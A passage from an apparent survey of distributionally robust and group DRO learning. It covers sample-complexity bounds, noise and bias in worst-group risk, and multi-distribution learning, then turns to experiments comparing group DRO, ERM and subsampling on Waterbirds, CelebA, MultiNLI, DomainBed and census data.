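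The table shows how the number of examples depends on m and on the permitted excess ε, leaving out constants and terms that do not depend on m. The last column gives the increase when m goes from 4 to 64.

| Result | Examples needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | m² log m / ε² | 768 times |
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues | m log m / ε² | 48 times |
| Soma and colleagues, best version | m / ε² | 16 times |
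| Lower bound | m / ε² | 16 times |

The lower bound applies to the hardest problems. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) considers problems where, for every predictor, at most β groups have clearly higher risks than the others. In these problems, β can replace m in the leading term. With 1,000 hospitals, of which at most 10 are difficult for any one predictor, this could reduce that term by a factor of 100, although identifying the difficult hospitals also takes data.

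These rates assume that one can draw as many examples as needed from every group. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also study groups with fixed, unequal numbers of examples, from n_1 for the largest to n_m for the smallest. Their better method draws from every group in each round, with larger batches from larger groups. Up to a logarithmic factor, the excess risk for group i is of order 1/n_m + 1/√n_i. For hospitals with 10,000 and 100 patients, this gives 0.02 and 0.11, close to the 0.01 and 0.1 for learning from each hospital alone. A simpler method, which draws from each group with probability proportional to its size, gives 0.01 and 1. To obtain such rates, they multiply each group's risk by a scale factor, so they no longer minimize the plain maximum.

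### What is lost without convexity

The risk of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one, so the first inequality in the proof fails. Gradient steps also no longer guarantee low cumulative regret for the predictor, because they can get stuck in a local minimum.

Sagawa and colleagues give an example where no choice of weights makes minimizing the weighted average risk yield the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk. To see how this can happen, suppose three predictors have risks (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) in two environments. The third has the smallest maximum risk. With weights q and 1 − q, the weighted averages are 1 − q, q and 0.6. At least one of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so minimizing the average always selects a predictor with a maximum risk of 1. With convex losses, suitable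 weights exist, because the stationary point in Arjovsky's result is then a minimum.

Tossing a coin to choose between the first two predictors gives an expected risk of 0.5 in both environments, which is better than 0.6. Randomizing restores the saddle point because the expected risk is linear in the probabilities of the predictors. However, a random choice may be hard to justify to a patient whose diagnosis depends on it.

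For a single non-random network, the usual guarantee is local. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), the adversary controls the parameters of a diffusion model, a network that generates data, so the inner maximization is difficult as well. The paper notes that a global guarantee usually cannot be proved and instead studies whether the gradient of the worst-case loss converges to zero, which can also happen at a poor local minimum.

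Stronger results exist for simple models, but not for networks with many layers. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies a single artificial neuron, whose output is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of its inputs. With enough data per group and suitable assumptions about the inputs, the error measure in its convergence proof grows with the squared distance from the best weights, apart from a term proportional to the loss that remains at those weights. The proof also shows that the algorithm's weights always stay close to the best ones.

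Another way to regain convexity is to fix part of the model. Freni and colleagues first fit ordinary regression trees, which divide the inputs into regions and predict one number in each region. In the simplest version of their method, they keep the regions and change only those numbers to minimize the training maximum. With the squared error, this is a convex problem. In a simulation with three environments, they measured the mean squared distance from the true minimax predictor over 100 runs. It was 2.25 for their method, 6.97 for an ordinary random forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network. The network had the right objective, yet it ended up further from the solution than a forest that ignored the environments. Differences between forests and networks may explain part of this gap, so the simulation does not measure the effect of non-convexity alone. (Networks that fit every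 training example raise another problem, since all their training risks are then nearly zero.)

### Noise in the largest risk

Suppose that a predictor has the same risk in two environments, and that independent samples give unbiased estimates of the two risks, each with a normal error of standard deviation s. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their absolute difference. The difference between the estimates has standard deviation s√2 and an average absolute value of 2s/√π, so their maximum overestimates the worst-case risk by s/√π, or 0.56s, on average.

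The bias grows with the number of environments, to 1.54s for ten and 2.51s for a hundred. With 100 patients per hospital and a true error rate of 20 percent everywhere, s is 4 percentage points. The worst of a hundred hospitals then appears to have an error rate of about 30 percent. An algorithm that reacts to such differences shifts weight towards hospitals with unlucky samples.

Large weights on small groups also increase the variance. Take 9,900 examples from one hospital and 100 from another, with equally variable losses, and give each hospital half the weight. The variance of the weighted mean loss is

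σ²(0.5²/9,900 + 0.5²/100),

where σ² is the variance of a single loss. This is the variance of a plain average of only 396 examples. If all the weight moves to the small hospital, 100 examples remain. Drawing the small hospital's records more often makes individual steps steadier, but the algorithm then sees the same 100 patients repeatedly.

Limiting the weights reduces this variance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues study the average of the k highest group risks in place of the maximum, which caps each group's weight at 1/k. With k = 10, no hospital can have more than a tenth of the weight. They propose this mainly to prevent one unusual group from dominating, but it weakens the guarantee for the worst hospital.

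For balls around a single training distribution, small batches produce the opposite bias. For the ten patients in the earlier example, CVaR with α = 0.2 was 0.8. In a random batch of five patients, drawn with replacement, CVaR is the highest loss in the batch, which averages 0.66. In batches of ten, CVaR averages 0.72. Small batches often leave out the patients with the highest losses, so on average they underestimate the worst case. Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is in this direction for all the balls they study, because CVaR and similar measures are minima over an auxiliary threshold, and the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the average.

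For losses between 0 and B and batches of n examples, the bias for CVaR is at most a constant times B/√(αn). It falls faster, at a rate of 1/n, if the distribution of the losses has no large gaps. The variance of the estimated gradient is at most of order G²/(αn), where G bounds the norm of a single gradient. A small α therefore makes both bias and variance worse. For a χ²-ball of fixed radius, the variance may not fall at all as batches grow. Penalizing the adversary for distance instead of setting a strict limit avoids this.

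Levy and colleagues also reduce the bias without always using large batches. Their multilevel method draws a batch of random size, usually small. It computes the gradient for the whole batch and subtracts the average of the gradients for its two halves. It then divides this difference by the probability of the chosen size and adds a small-batch estimate. The result is, on average, the gradient of a very large batch, but the expected number of examples grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. For CVaR with a convex loss, the method needs on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations, regardless of training set size, and no method can do substantially better.

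In their experiments with linear classifiers for digits and photographs, the sampling methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use all the data at each step. The bias became negligible with batches as small as ten. The multilevel method has the better theoretical guarantee, but it did worse in practice than ordinary small batches because its gradients were noisier.

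### How much data several distributions require

The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning is the total number of examples a learner needs to bring its largest error over k distributions within ε of the best possible. The learner may choose which distribution to sample next. If the set of classifiers has VC-dimension d, learning on one distribution takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so drawing that many from each of the k distributions takes on the order of dk/ε².

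Choosing samples adaptively requires far fewer of them. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) used the game described above to prove an upper bound of (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε, and also proved a lower bound of (d + k)/ε². Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the remaining gap as an open problem. Two papers closed it almost simultaneously. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, matched the lower bound up to a slowly growing factor, and Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, matched it up to logarithms. The table omits constants and logarithms and uses d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01.

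| Result | Examples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from each distribution | dk/ε² | 1 billion |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 21 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 100 billion |
| Peng | (d + k)/ε² · (k/ε)^o(1) | 11 million times a slowly growing factor |
| Zhang, Zhan and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 11 million |
| Lower bound | (d + k)/ε² | 11 million |

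The bound with d/ε⁴ is smaller than the one above it only when k exceeds about 1/ε³, which is a million distributions here. In the best bound, k is added to d instead of multiplying it. Roughly, the learner needs enough samples to learn one classifier, plus a smaller number from each distribution to measure its errors. The algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues requires only a routine that performs ERM on weighted data, whereas Peng's algorithm can take exponential time even with such a routine.

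The efficient methods return a randomized classifier, as in the coin-toss example. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that finding a single classifier from the original set can require dk/ε² examples, which eliminates the entire reduction in sample size. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) cites a result that turning the randomized classifiers into deterministic ones is computationally hard.

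Less data is needed when the smallest achievable worst-case error, ν, is low. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) improves the bound to (d + k)(ε + ν)/ε², which for ν = 0.02 reduces the 11 million examples to 330,000. All these reductions depend on deciding during training where to collect more data. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) examines how much more data is needed when only a few rounds of such decisions are allowed, as might happen in a study that had to order data from hospitals in advance.

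Hanashiro and colleagues show that noisy labels can make several distributions disproportionately expensive. They assume that one classifier in the set is the best possible everywhere, and that each label disagrees with it with a probability below one half. For a single distribution and constant noise, ERM then needs only about d/ε examples. One might hope for (d + k)/ε with k distributions, as in the noise-free case, but the requirement is at least of order

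d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε).

With the numbers above, this is 1.1 million examples instead of 110,000. It applies even if the learner can use a different classifier for each distribution.

The extra examples are needed for testing. Their algorithm trains on an equal mixture of the remaining distributions until the average excess error is at most ε/2, so at most half of them can have an excess error above ε. It then tests the classifier on each distribution, removes those where it succeeds, and repeats. A hundred distributions take about seven rounds. But each test needs on the order of 10,000 examples to distinguish an error rate of 25 percent from one of 26 percent, which gives a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this requirement, except by learning each distribution separately when d is small.

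### Environments without data

All the methods so far can estimate the risk in every environment that the maximum is taken over. Estimating the risk in an unseen environment requires knowledge of how environments differ.

If such knowledge gives a formula for the risk, even an infinite family can be manageable. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) analyses a method that solves the problem for a finite list of distributions, then searches the whole family for a worse one. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and repeats the process. Under suitable conditions, the method stops after finitely many rounds with a solution within ε of the optimum.

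Suppose the family in the linear example contains all β between −20 and 20, and the search starts with β = 10 and β = 20. The first solution is 0.204X1 + 0.060X2, whose highest risk in the family is 8.81, at β = −20. Adding β = −20 to the list changes the solution to f = X1, which has a risk of 1 everywhere, so the search finds nothing worse. The search needed only one addition, but it relied on the formula for R_β(f). If the formula contains coefficients that the data do not determine, the search must also maximize over them, as described earlier.

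REx goes beyond the training environments by giving some of their risks negative weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a repeated game to study how hard this makes the problem. In each round, the player chooses a predictor, and the adversary then chooses weights on the training risks that sum to one. The player knows these risks, and all of them are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate. Cumulative regret is the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the player's average loss eventually matches that of the best fixed predictor.

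When the weights are nonnegative, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call interpolation, the lowest cumulative regret a player can guarantee grows like log T. ERM on all the environments played so far achieves this rate, and knowing that the adversary can only mix a few given risks does not let the player improve on it.

For extrapolation, weights can be as low as −α, so the weighted risk may not be convex. For example, if α = 1 and the two risks are t² and t⁴ + t²/2 for a single parameter t, weights of 2 and −1 give 1.5t² − t⁴, which rises at first and then falls without limit as t moves away from 0. The adversary can play this function whenever the player chooses t between −1 and 1, and t² otherwise. The player's loss is then never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever t is outside that range. If the player chooses t outside the range in at least half of the T rounds, always choosing t =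 0 would have given a total loss of 0. Otherwise, always choosing t = 2 would have given a loss of −10 in more than half of the rounds and 4 in the rest. In both cases the cumulative regret is at least T/2, so no algorithm can guarantee that it grows more slowly than T.

That adversary responds to each choice. A weaker one must fix all its weights before the game begins, but even against this one, guaranteeing slower growth is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The proof takes a problem known to be hard, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected, and translates it into the game. Subtracting one strongly convex risk from a multiple of another cancels the curvature that made each easy to minimize and leaves a function that encodes the network.

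The amount of data needed rises less. Cumulative regret against this weaker adversary must grow at least as fast as √T, and ERM with a random linear term added to its objective achieves that rate if it is given approximate minimizers of non-convex functions. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the average regret per round is about 0.01 for extrapolation and 0.001 for interpolation.

The hardness result applies to negative weights on risks that may curve in complicated ways, so it does not show that every form of extrapolation is hard. In the linear example, a short calculation gave the best linear predictor for all real β. Rosenfeld and colleagues leave open which model of extrapolation is most useful and suggest that with negative weights, the problem may need further assumptions to be tractable.

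## What experiments with trained models show

Convergence proofs for group DRO assume a convex loss and concern the risks being minimized. They do not establish whether a trained neural network does better on new examples from its worst group. Researchers have tested this mainly with image and text classifiers.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues ran the best-known tests in 2019, on data sets with a known spurious feature. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would classify 95 percent of these images correctly but misclassify every image in the two smallest groups.

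In CelebA, the blond-hair task used to test DORO, the spurious feature is gender. About 24 percent of the women in the training images are blond, compared with 2 percent of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images. MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of the pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "never" or "nobody," 76 percent are contradictions, compared with 30 percent of the others. Only 1,521 pairs have a second sentence that contains such a word and follows from the first.

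Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group, and group DRO treats the groups as environments. The training algorithm uses each example's group, but the network does not receive it as input. Sagawa and colleagues started with ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, both already trained on large general data sets. They trained each further with ERM and with group DRO, using different amounts of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One form was a penalty on large weights, set to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

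The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

| Data set | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
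| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With standard regularization, group DRO had no advantage over ERM on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. With strong regularization or early stopping, its worst-group accuracy was far higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was at most about 3 points lower.

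Comparing the two methods at the same regularization setting exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because heavy regularization lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy. A heavily penalized network cannot fit every image, and ERM then fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. On Waterbirds, it classified only 35.7 percent of the worst group correctly even in training. When Sagawa and colleagues used the settings that worked best for each method on validation data, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 percent for ERM and 91.4 percent for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8 and 88.9 on CelebA, and 66.4 and 77.7 on MultiNLI.

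### When a network fits every training example

With standard regularization, the networks classified nearly every training example correctly, including those in the smallest groups. If the loss on every training example is below 0.001, then every group's training risk is also below 0.001, as is every weighted average of these risks. The network is therefore within 0.001 of the minimum for both ERM and group DRO, and the largest group training risk does not indicate which group the network will fail on later.

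The failure appears only on new images. A network can use the background to classify 95 percent of the Waterbirds training images and memorize the other 240 by details that occur in no other photograph. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small example. A linear classifier has one input that reliably indicates the class, another that is only correlated with it, and 1,200 inputs of noise. The unreliable input has a larger scale, so the classifier learns to use it faster. Trained with ERM, the classifier used that input for the common cases and the noise to memorize the exceptions, although the reliable input alone would have had an error rate of about one in 100 billion.

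Group DRO and empirical risk minimization can perform differently even when both fit the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds with standard regularization, both fit all the training images, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher. Although the two objectives had the same minimum, training on them produced different networks.

Regularization helps because it keeps the training risks above zero, so that they still differ between groups. It also brings training and test accuracy closer together, but less so for small groups. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size, minimizing the largest value of

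(training risk in group g) + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The network therefore has to fit the small group more closely than the large one. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 on CelebA. With C = 4, the method overcompensated, and the larger groups suffered.

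### Why changing the weights may change nothing

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical explanation. It covers all methods that repeatedly take a step to reduce a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change from step to step. These methods include group DRO, CVaR and importance weighting, which gives every group the same fixed total weight.

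When a linear predictor with more coefficients than training examples is trained with squared error, each gradient step adds a multiple of each example's input vector to the coefficients. Weighting the examples differently changes only the size of these multiples.

Suppose two training examples have inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and outcomes 3 and 0. If all coefficients start at zero, training keeps them in the form s(1, 0, 1) + t(0, 1, 1). Only s = 2 and t = −1 fit both examples, which gives the coefficients (2, −1, 1). The coefficients (3, 0, 0) also fit both examples and might work better elsewhere, but no weighting of the two examples leads to them.

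The theorem requires linearly independent input vectors and a training loss that goes to zero. With a small enough step size, the loss goes to zero if each example's weight converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues checked the result by training a linear model on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients.

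The result also holds for very wide neural networks trained with the squared error. After long training from the same starting point, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network differ by at most on the order of w^(−1/4), where w is the width of the layers. Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound. Adding a weak penalty on the weights changes this only slightly. If the average training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ by at most on the order of √ε, plus the term that depends on width. In the experiment with six images, a small penalty again led all three methods to the same coefficients. A penalty 100 times larger led them to different coefficients, but it also kept the training loss from reaching zero.

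Classifiers usually minimize the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the coefficients grow without limit. Linear classifiers trained this way converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples are, so changing their weights does not move it. Zhai and colleagues could not extend this result to wide networks trained without a regularization penalty.

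The theory explains the CelebA result with standard regularization better than the Waterbirds result. It assumes that training continues for a very long time, which rules out early stopping. It also applies to networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' argument that results for such networks may not transfer to ordinary ones.

Changing the loss can restore the effect of the weights. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. For linear classifiers, replacing it with a loss that falls like a power of the margin makes the direction the classifier converges to depend on the weights. Another option is to require larger margins for smaller groups.

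### Balancing the groups by discarding data

Deleting an example is different from giving it a small weight. The theorem requires every weight to stay positive and compares methods that must fit the same examples. A network trained without most of the landbirds on land has fewer images to fit, and the background no longer predicts the label in those images.

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with this kind of balancing. In group subsampling, they discarded examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. In group reweighting, they kept all the data but drew from each group equally often. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and data set, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

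| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 images, less than 5 percent of the data. The network trained on them did at least as well as group DRO trained on all 4,795, though the difference of 2 points is within the variation between runs. Averaged over the three data sets other than MultiNLI, subsampling reached 82.2 percent and group DRO 81.3 percent. Subsampling took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO.

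MultiNLI is an exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the spurious feature helps with only a small proportion of the examples. Only 7 percent of the pairs have one of the negation words in the second sentence, so balancing all six groups discards about 96 percent of the data to correct a problem in a small part of it. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that drawing from each group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8 percent on MultiNLI, lower than ERM's. Group DRO adjusts its weights to the losses, whereas fixed weights based on group size ignore how hard each group is.

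ERM's worst-group accuracy was much higher here than in 2019, rising from 63.7 to 85.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 47.8 to 79.7 percent on CelebA. Group DRO's lead therefore fell from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. The two studies used the same type of network but differed in several training details, including the range of settings they tried. Much of group DRO's original advantage on images therefore came from comparing it with a weak version of ERM. On MultiNLI, its lead was about the same in both studies, at 11 and 10 points.

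Group labels mattered more in the validation data than in the training data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy over the four data sets fell by 14.9 points, to 65.6 percent. ERM, which uses no group labels in training, reached 73.5 percent when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy. Someone who can label the groups of only a few thousand examples may do better to use those labels for choosing a model. DORO's experiments, described earlier, also depended on group labels in the validation data.

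*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error? (2022)* gives a theoretical explanation for the success of subsampling, proving that balancing the groups by discarding data can lower a maximum-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. The classifier's boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group is likely to contain more of these than a small one. Discarding most of the large group removes many of its extreme examples, whereas reweighting keeps them.

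### Changes within a group

These tests all use the same groups in training and testing, so the test distribution is close to some mixture of the training groups. Group DRO has no guarantee when the distribution within a group changes. A classifier might learn to recognize the 56 waterbirds on land in the training data and still fail on other waterbird species on land.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Most of the methods it compares lost notable worst-group accuracy after the change. PDE had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7 percent. The paper's method, which allows for changes within each group as well as changes in the groups' shares, kept a high worst-group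 accuracy. The test somewhat favors this method, which was designed for this kind of shift. Even so, a high score on the original test data was a poor predictor of performance after a moderate change in one group.

### Environments absent from training

Performance in new environments is harder to study, partly because published comparisons have used different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common set of tests with seven collections of images and nine training methods, including ERM, group DRO and IRM. In PACS, one of the collections, the environments are four styles of picture (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches). For each test, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a network on all the environments but one and measured its accuracy on the one left out. They tried 20 random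 settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or exceeded the state of the art on every data set. On four data sets, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best published results. Part of that lead may come from their use of ResNet-50, since most earlier work on some of these data sets used the smaller ResNet-18. But this also weakens the earlier claims, which credited gains to new training methods without comparing them with a strong version of ERM.

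*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary of the DomainBed and WILDS results, in most cases none of the methods designed for distribution shift improved on ERM, even with early stopping. In the quantile experiments on animal photographs reported earlier, group DRO also had a higher risk than ERM on the worst test camera.

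This is less surprising given that group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments, and sketches are not a mixture of art, cartoons and photographs. Group DRO can still help if the hardest training environment resembles the new one.

The choice of settings complicates these comparisons, because there are no validation data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating this choice as part of each training method, and they compare three ways of making it:

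- **Training-environment validation** sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment, pools these parts and chooses the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new environment is similar to the old ones.
- **Leave-one-out validation** holds out each training environment in turn and chooses the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out environments. It assumes that all environments come from a common source.
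- **Oracle selection** uses validation data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark, and they limit it to 20 attempts per method without early stopping.

*SAND-mask* (2021) lists DomainBed results for ERM in which average accuracy over the seven data sets was 66.6 percent with training-environment validation and 68.7 percent with oracle selection. This 2.1-point difference comes only from how the settings were chosen, yet it is larger than ERM's lead over the best earlier result on any of the four data sets. Most of it comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where accuracy was 6.3 and 6.9 points higher with oracle selection.

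The first two selection methods have a further drawback for group DRO. Both choose the settings with the best average accuracy, so they may reject settings that give up some average accuracy to improve accuracy in the worst environment. Idrissi and colleagues found that selecting by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy when the groups are known. DomainBed doesn't test group DRO with settings chosen by worst-case accuracy across held-out training environments.

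The main DomainBed scores are also averages over the test environments, so they do not measure worst-case risk. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, ERM's average accuracy was 77.4 percent, compared with 75.9 for the best earlier method. But ERM's lowest accuracy on any one environment was 63.3 percent, compared with 67.6 for the earlier method. The order also reverses on PACS, where ERM's average was 1.2 points higher but its lowest accuracy was 0.6 points lower. These minimum scores are only a rough substitute for worst-case risk, because the accuracy on each environment comes from a different network, trained without that environment.

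More recent work still uses averages. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite doubts about whether methods that look for invariance consistently beat strong versions of ERM, and they drop the requirement of a single predictor for all environments. Their method trains one classifier per training environment. For a new environment, it compares unlabelled images with the training images and gives more weight to the classifiers from similar environments. They report gains in overall and group-averaged accuracy on iWildCam and on FMoW, a collection of satellite images. Part of the gain may come from the images of the new environment, which ERM has no access to.

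Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on data in which some classes are rare. They add a term to the loss that pulls together the network's features for images of the same class from different environments. They justify this with a bound on the risk in a new environment, but one step in deriving it limits the distance between two feature distributions by a sum that includes the diameter of the feature space. That distance cannot exceed the diameter anyway, so the step gives no information, and the case for the method rests on the benchmark results.

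### Random forests that minimize the maximum risk

Most of these experiments test classification with neural networks, where a poor result may come from the criterion, the optimization or overfitting. These causes are easier to separate in Freni and colleagues' experiments with forests, because their main method takes ordinary trees and resets their predictions to minimize the largest risk across the training environments, which is a convex problem.

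One of their simulations is simple enough to check by hand. The single input X is uniform between −4 and 4, and Y has one slope for negative X and another for positive X, plus noise with variance 0.25. The pairs of slopes in the three environments are (−0.5, 4), (3, 0.5) and (2.5, 1). For a predictor with slopes a and b, the mean squared error in an environment with slopes α and β is

(8/3)[(a − α)² + (b − β)²] + 0.25.

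The second and third environments are similar, so the average error is lowest at slopes close to theirs, (1.67, 1.83). The error there is 25.29 in the first environment, 9.73 in the second and 3.95 in the third. The maximum error is smallest at (1.25, 2.25), halfway between the slopes of the first two environments, which are the furthest apart. The errors there are 16.58, 16.58 and 8.58.

Freni and colleagues fitted forests to 1,000 examples and repeated the experiment 20 times. The table compares the results on new data from the same environments with these exact values.

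| Predictor | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 |
| Forest with reset values | 16.75 | 13.65 |
| Best possible for the average | 25.29 | 12.99 |
| Best possible for the maximum | 16.58 | 13.92 |

Resetting the values reduced the largest error by a third and raised the average error by 6 percent. The results were almost as good as those of a version that also considers the largest error whenever it divides the inputs into regions, and resetting took about a second instead of 39.

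In the simulation described earlier, the modified forest came closest to the true minimax predictor, with a mean squared distance of 2.25, compared with 4.48 for magging. The distribution of the inputs differed between environments in that simulation, and magging does not allow for such differences. When Freni and colleagues made all the environments identical, so that protection against the worst one was unnecessary, the modified forest did as well as the ordinary one.

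Their test on real data used house values and other information on 20,640 small areas from the 1990 California census. They treated counties as environments and divided the 25 largest into five folds of neighboring counties. Each method learned from 20 counties and predicted house values in the other five. The table gives the mean squared error in the county where each method did worst.

| Held-out fold | Ordinary forest | Forest minimizing the maximum | Magging | Neural group DRO |
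|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.474 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.950 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.754 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.352 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 0.768 |

The forest that minimizes the training maximum had the lowest error in four of the five folds. The improvement was 23 percent in fold III and between 3 and 7 percent in the other three. In fold II, its error was 24 percent higher than the ordinary forest's. Freni and colleagues point out that the counties in fold II are relatively easy to predict, so protection against difficult counties may have little value there. Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest in every fold.

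They also drew 200 random sets of five test counties, and their method had the lower maximum error in 126 of them. A binomial test gives a p-value of 0.0001, but it treats the 200 comparisons as independent. The sets overlap heavily because they all come from the same 25 counties, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Unlike the simulations, this experiment tested on counties absent from training, where the guarantee for mixtures does not apply, and minimizing the maximum training error still helped in most of the sets.

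### Language models and pretraining

Text-generating models are less likely than classifiers to fit their training data perfectly. They predict the next word, and because many words can follow the same passage, even the best model has a loss well above zero. Sagawa and colleagues cite Oren and others (2019), who applied group DRO to generative models with shifts between data sources. Sagawa's group notes that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in such models, so the highest training loss across sources can still distinguish between them without strong regularization.

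However, unequal noise is a problem here because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Suppose that the lowest attainable loss per word is 2 for encyclopedia articles and 4 for chat messages, and that a model has losses of 2.5 and 4.1. The model can then improve by 0.5 on the articles but only 0.1 on the chat messages. Group DRO would still put more weight on the chat messages because their loss is higher, whereas minimizing the maximum regret would put the weight on the articles.

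Group DRO is also still used for smaller prediction problems. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to medical data, grouping patients by which combination of tests they have had. The shares of these groups may change with clinical practice, which is the kind of shift that mixtures describe. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) works on the group weights, using a setting that controls how far they may move from equal, and gives the largest validation loss among the groups as an example of a criterion for judging the result.

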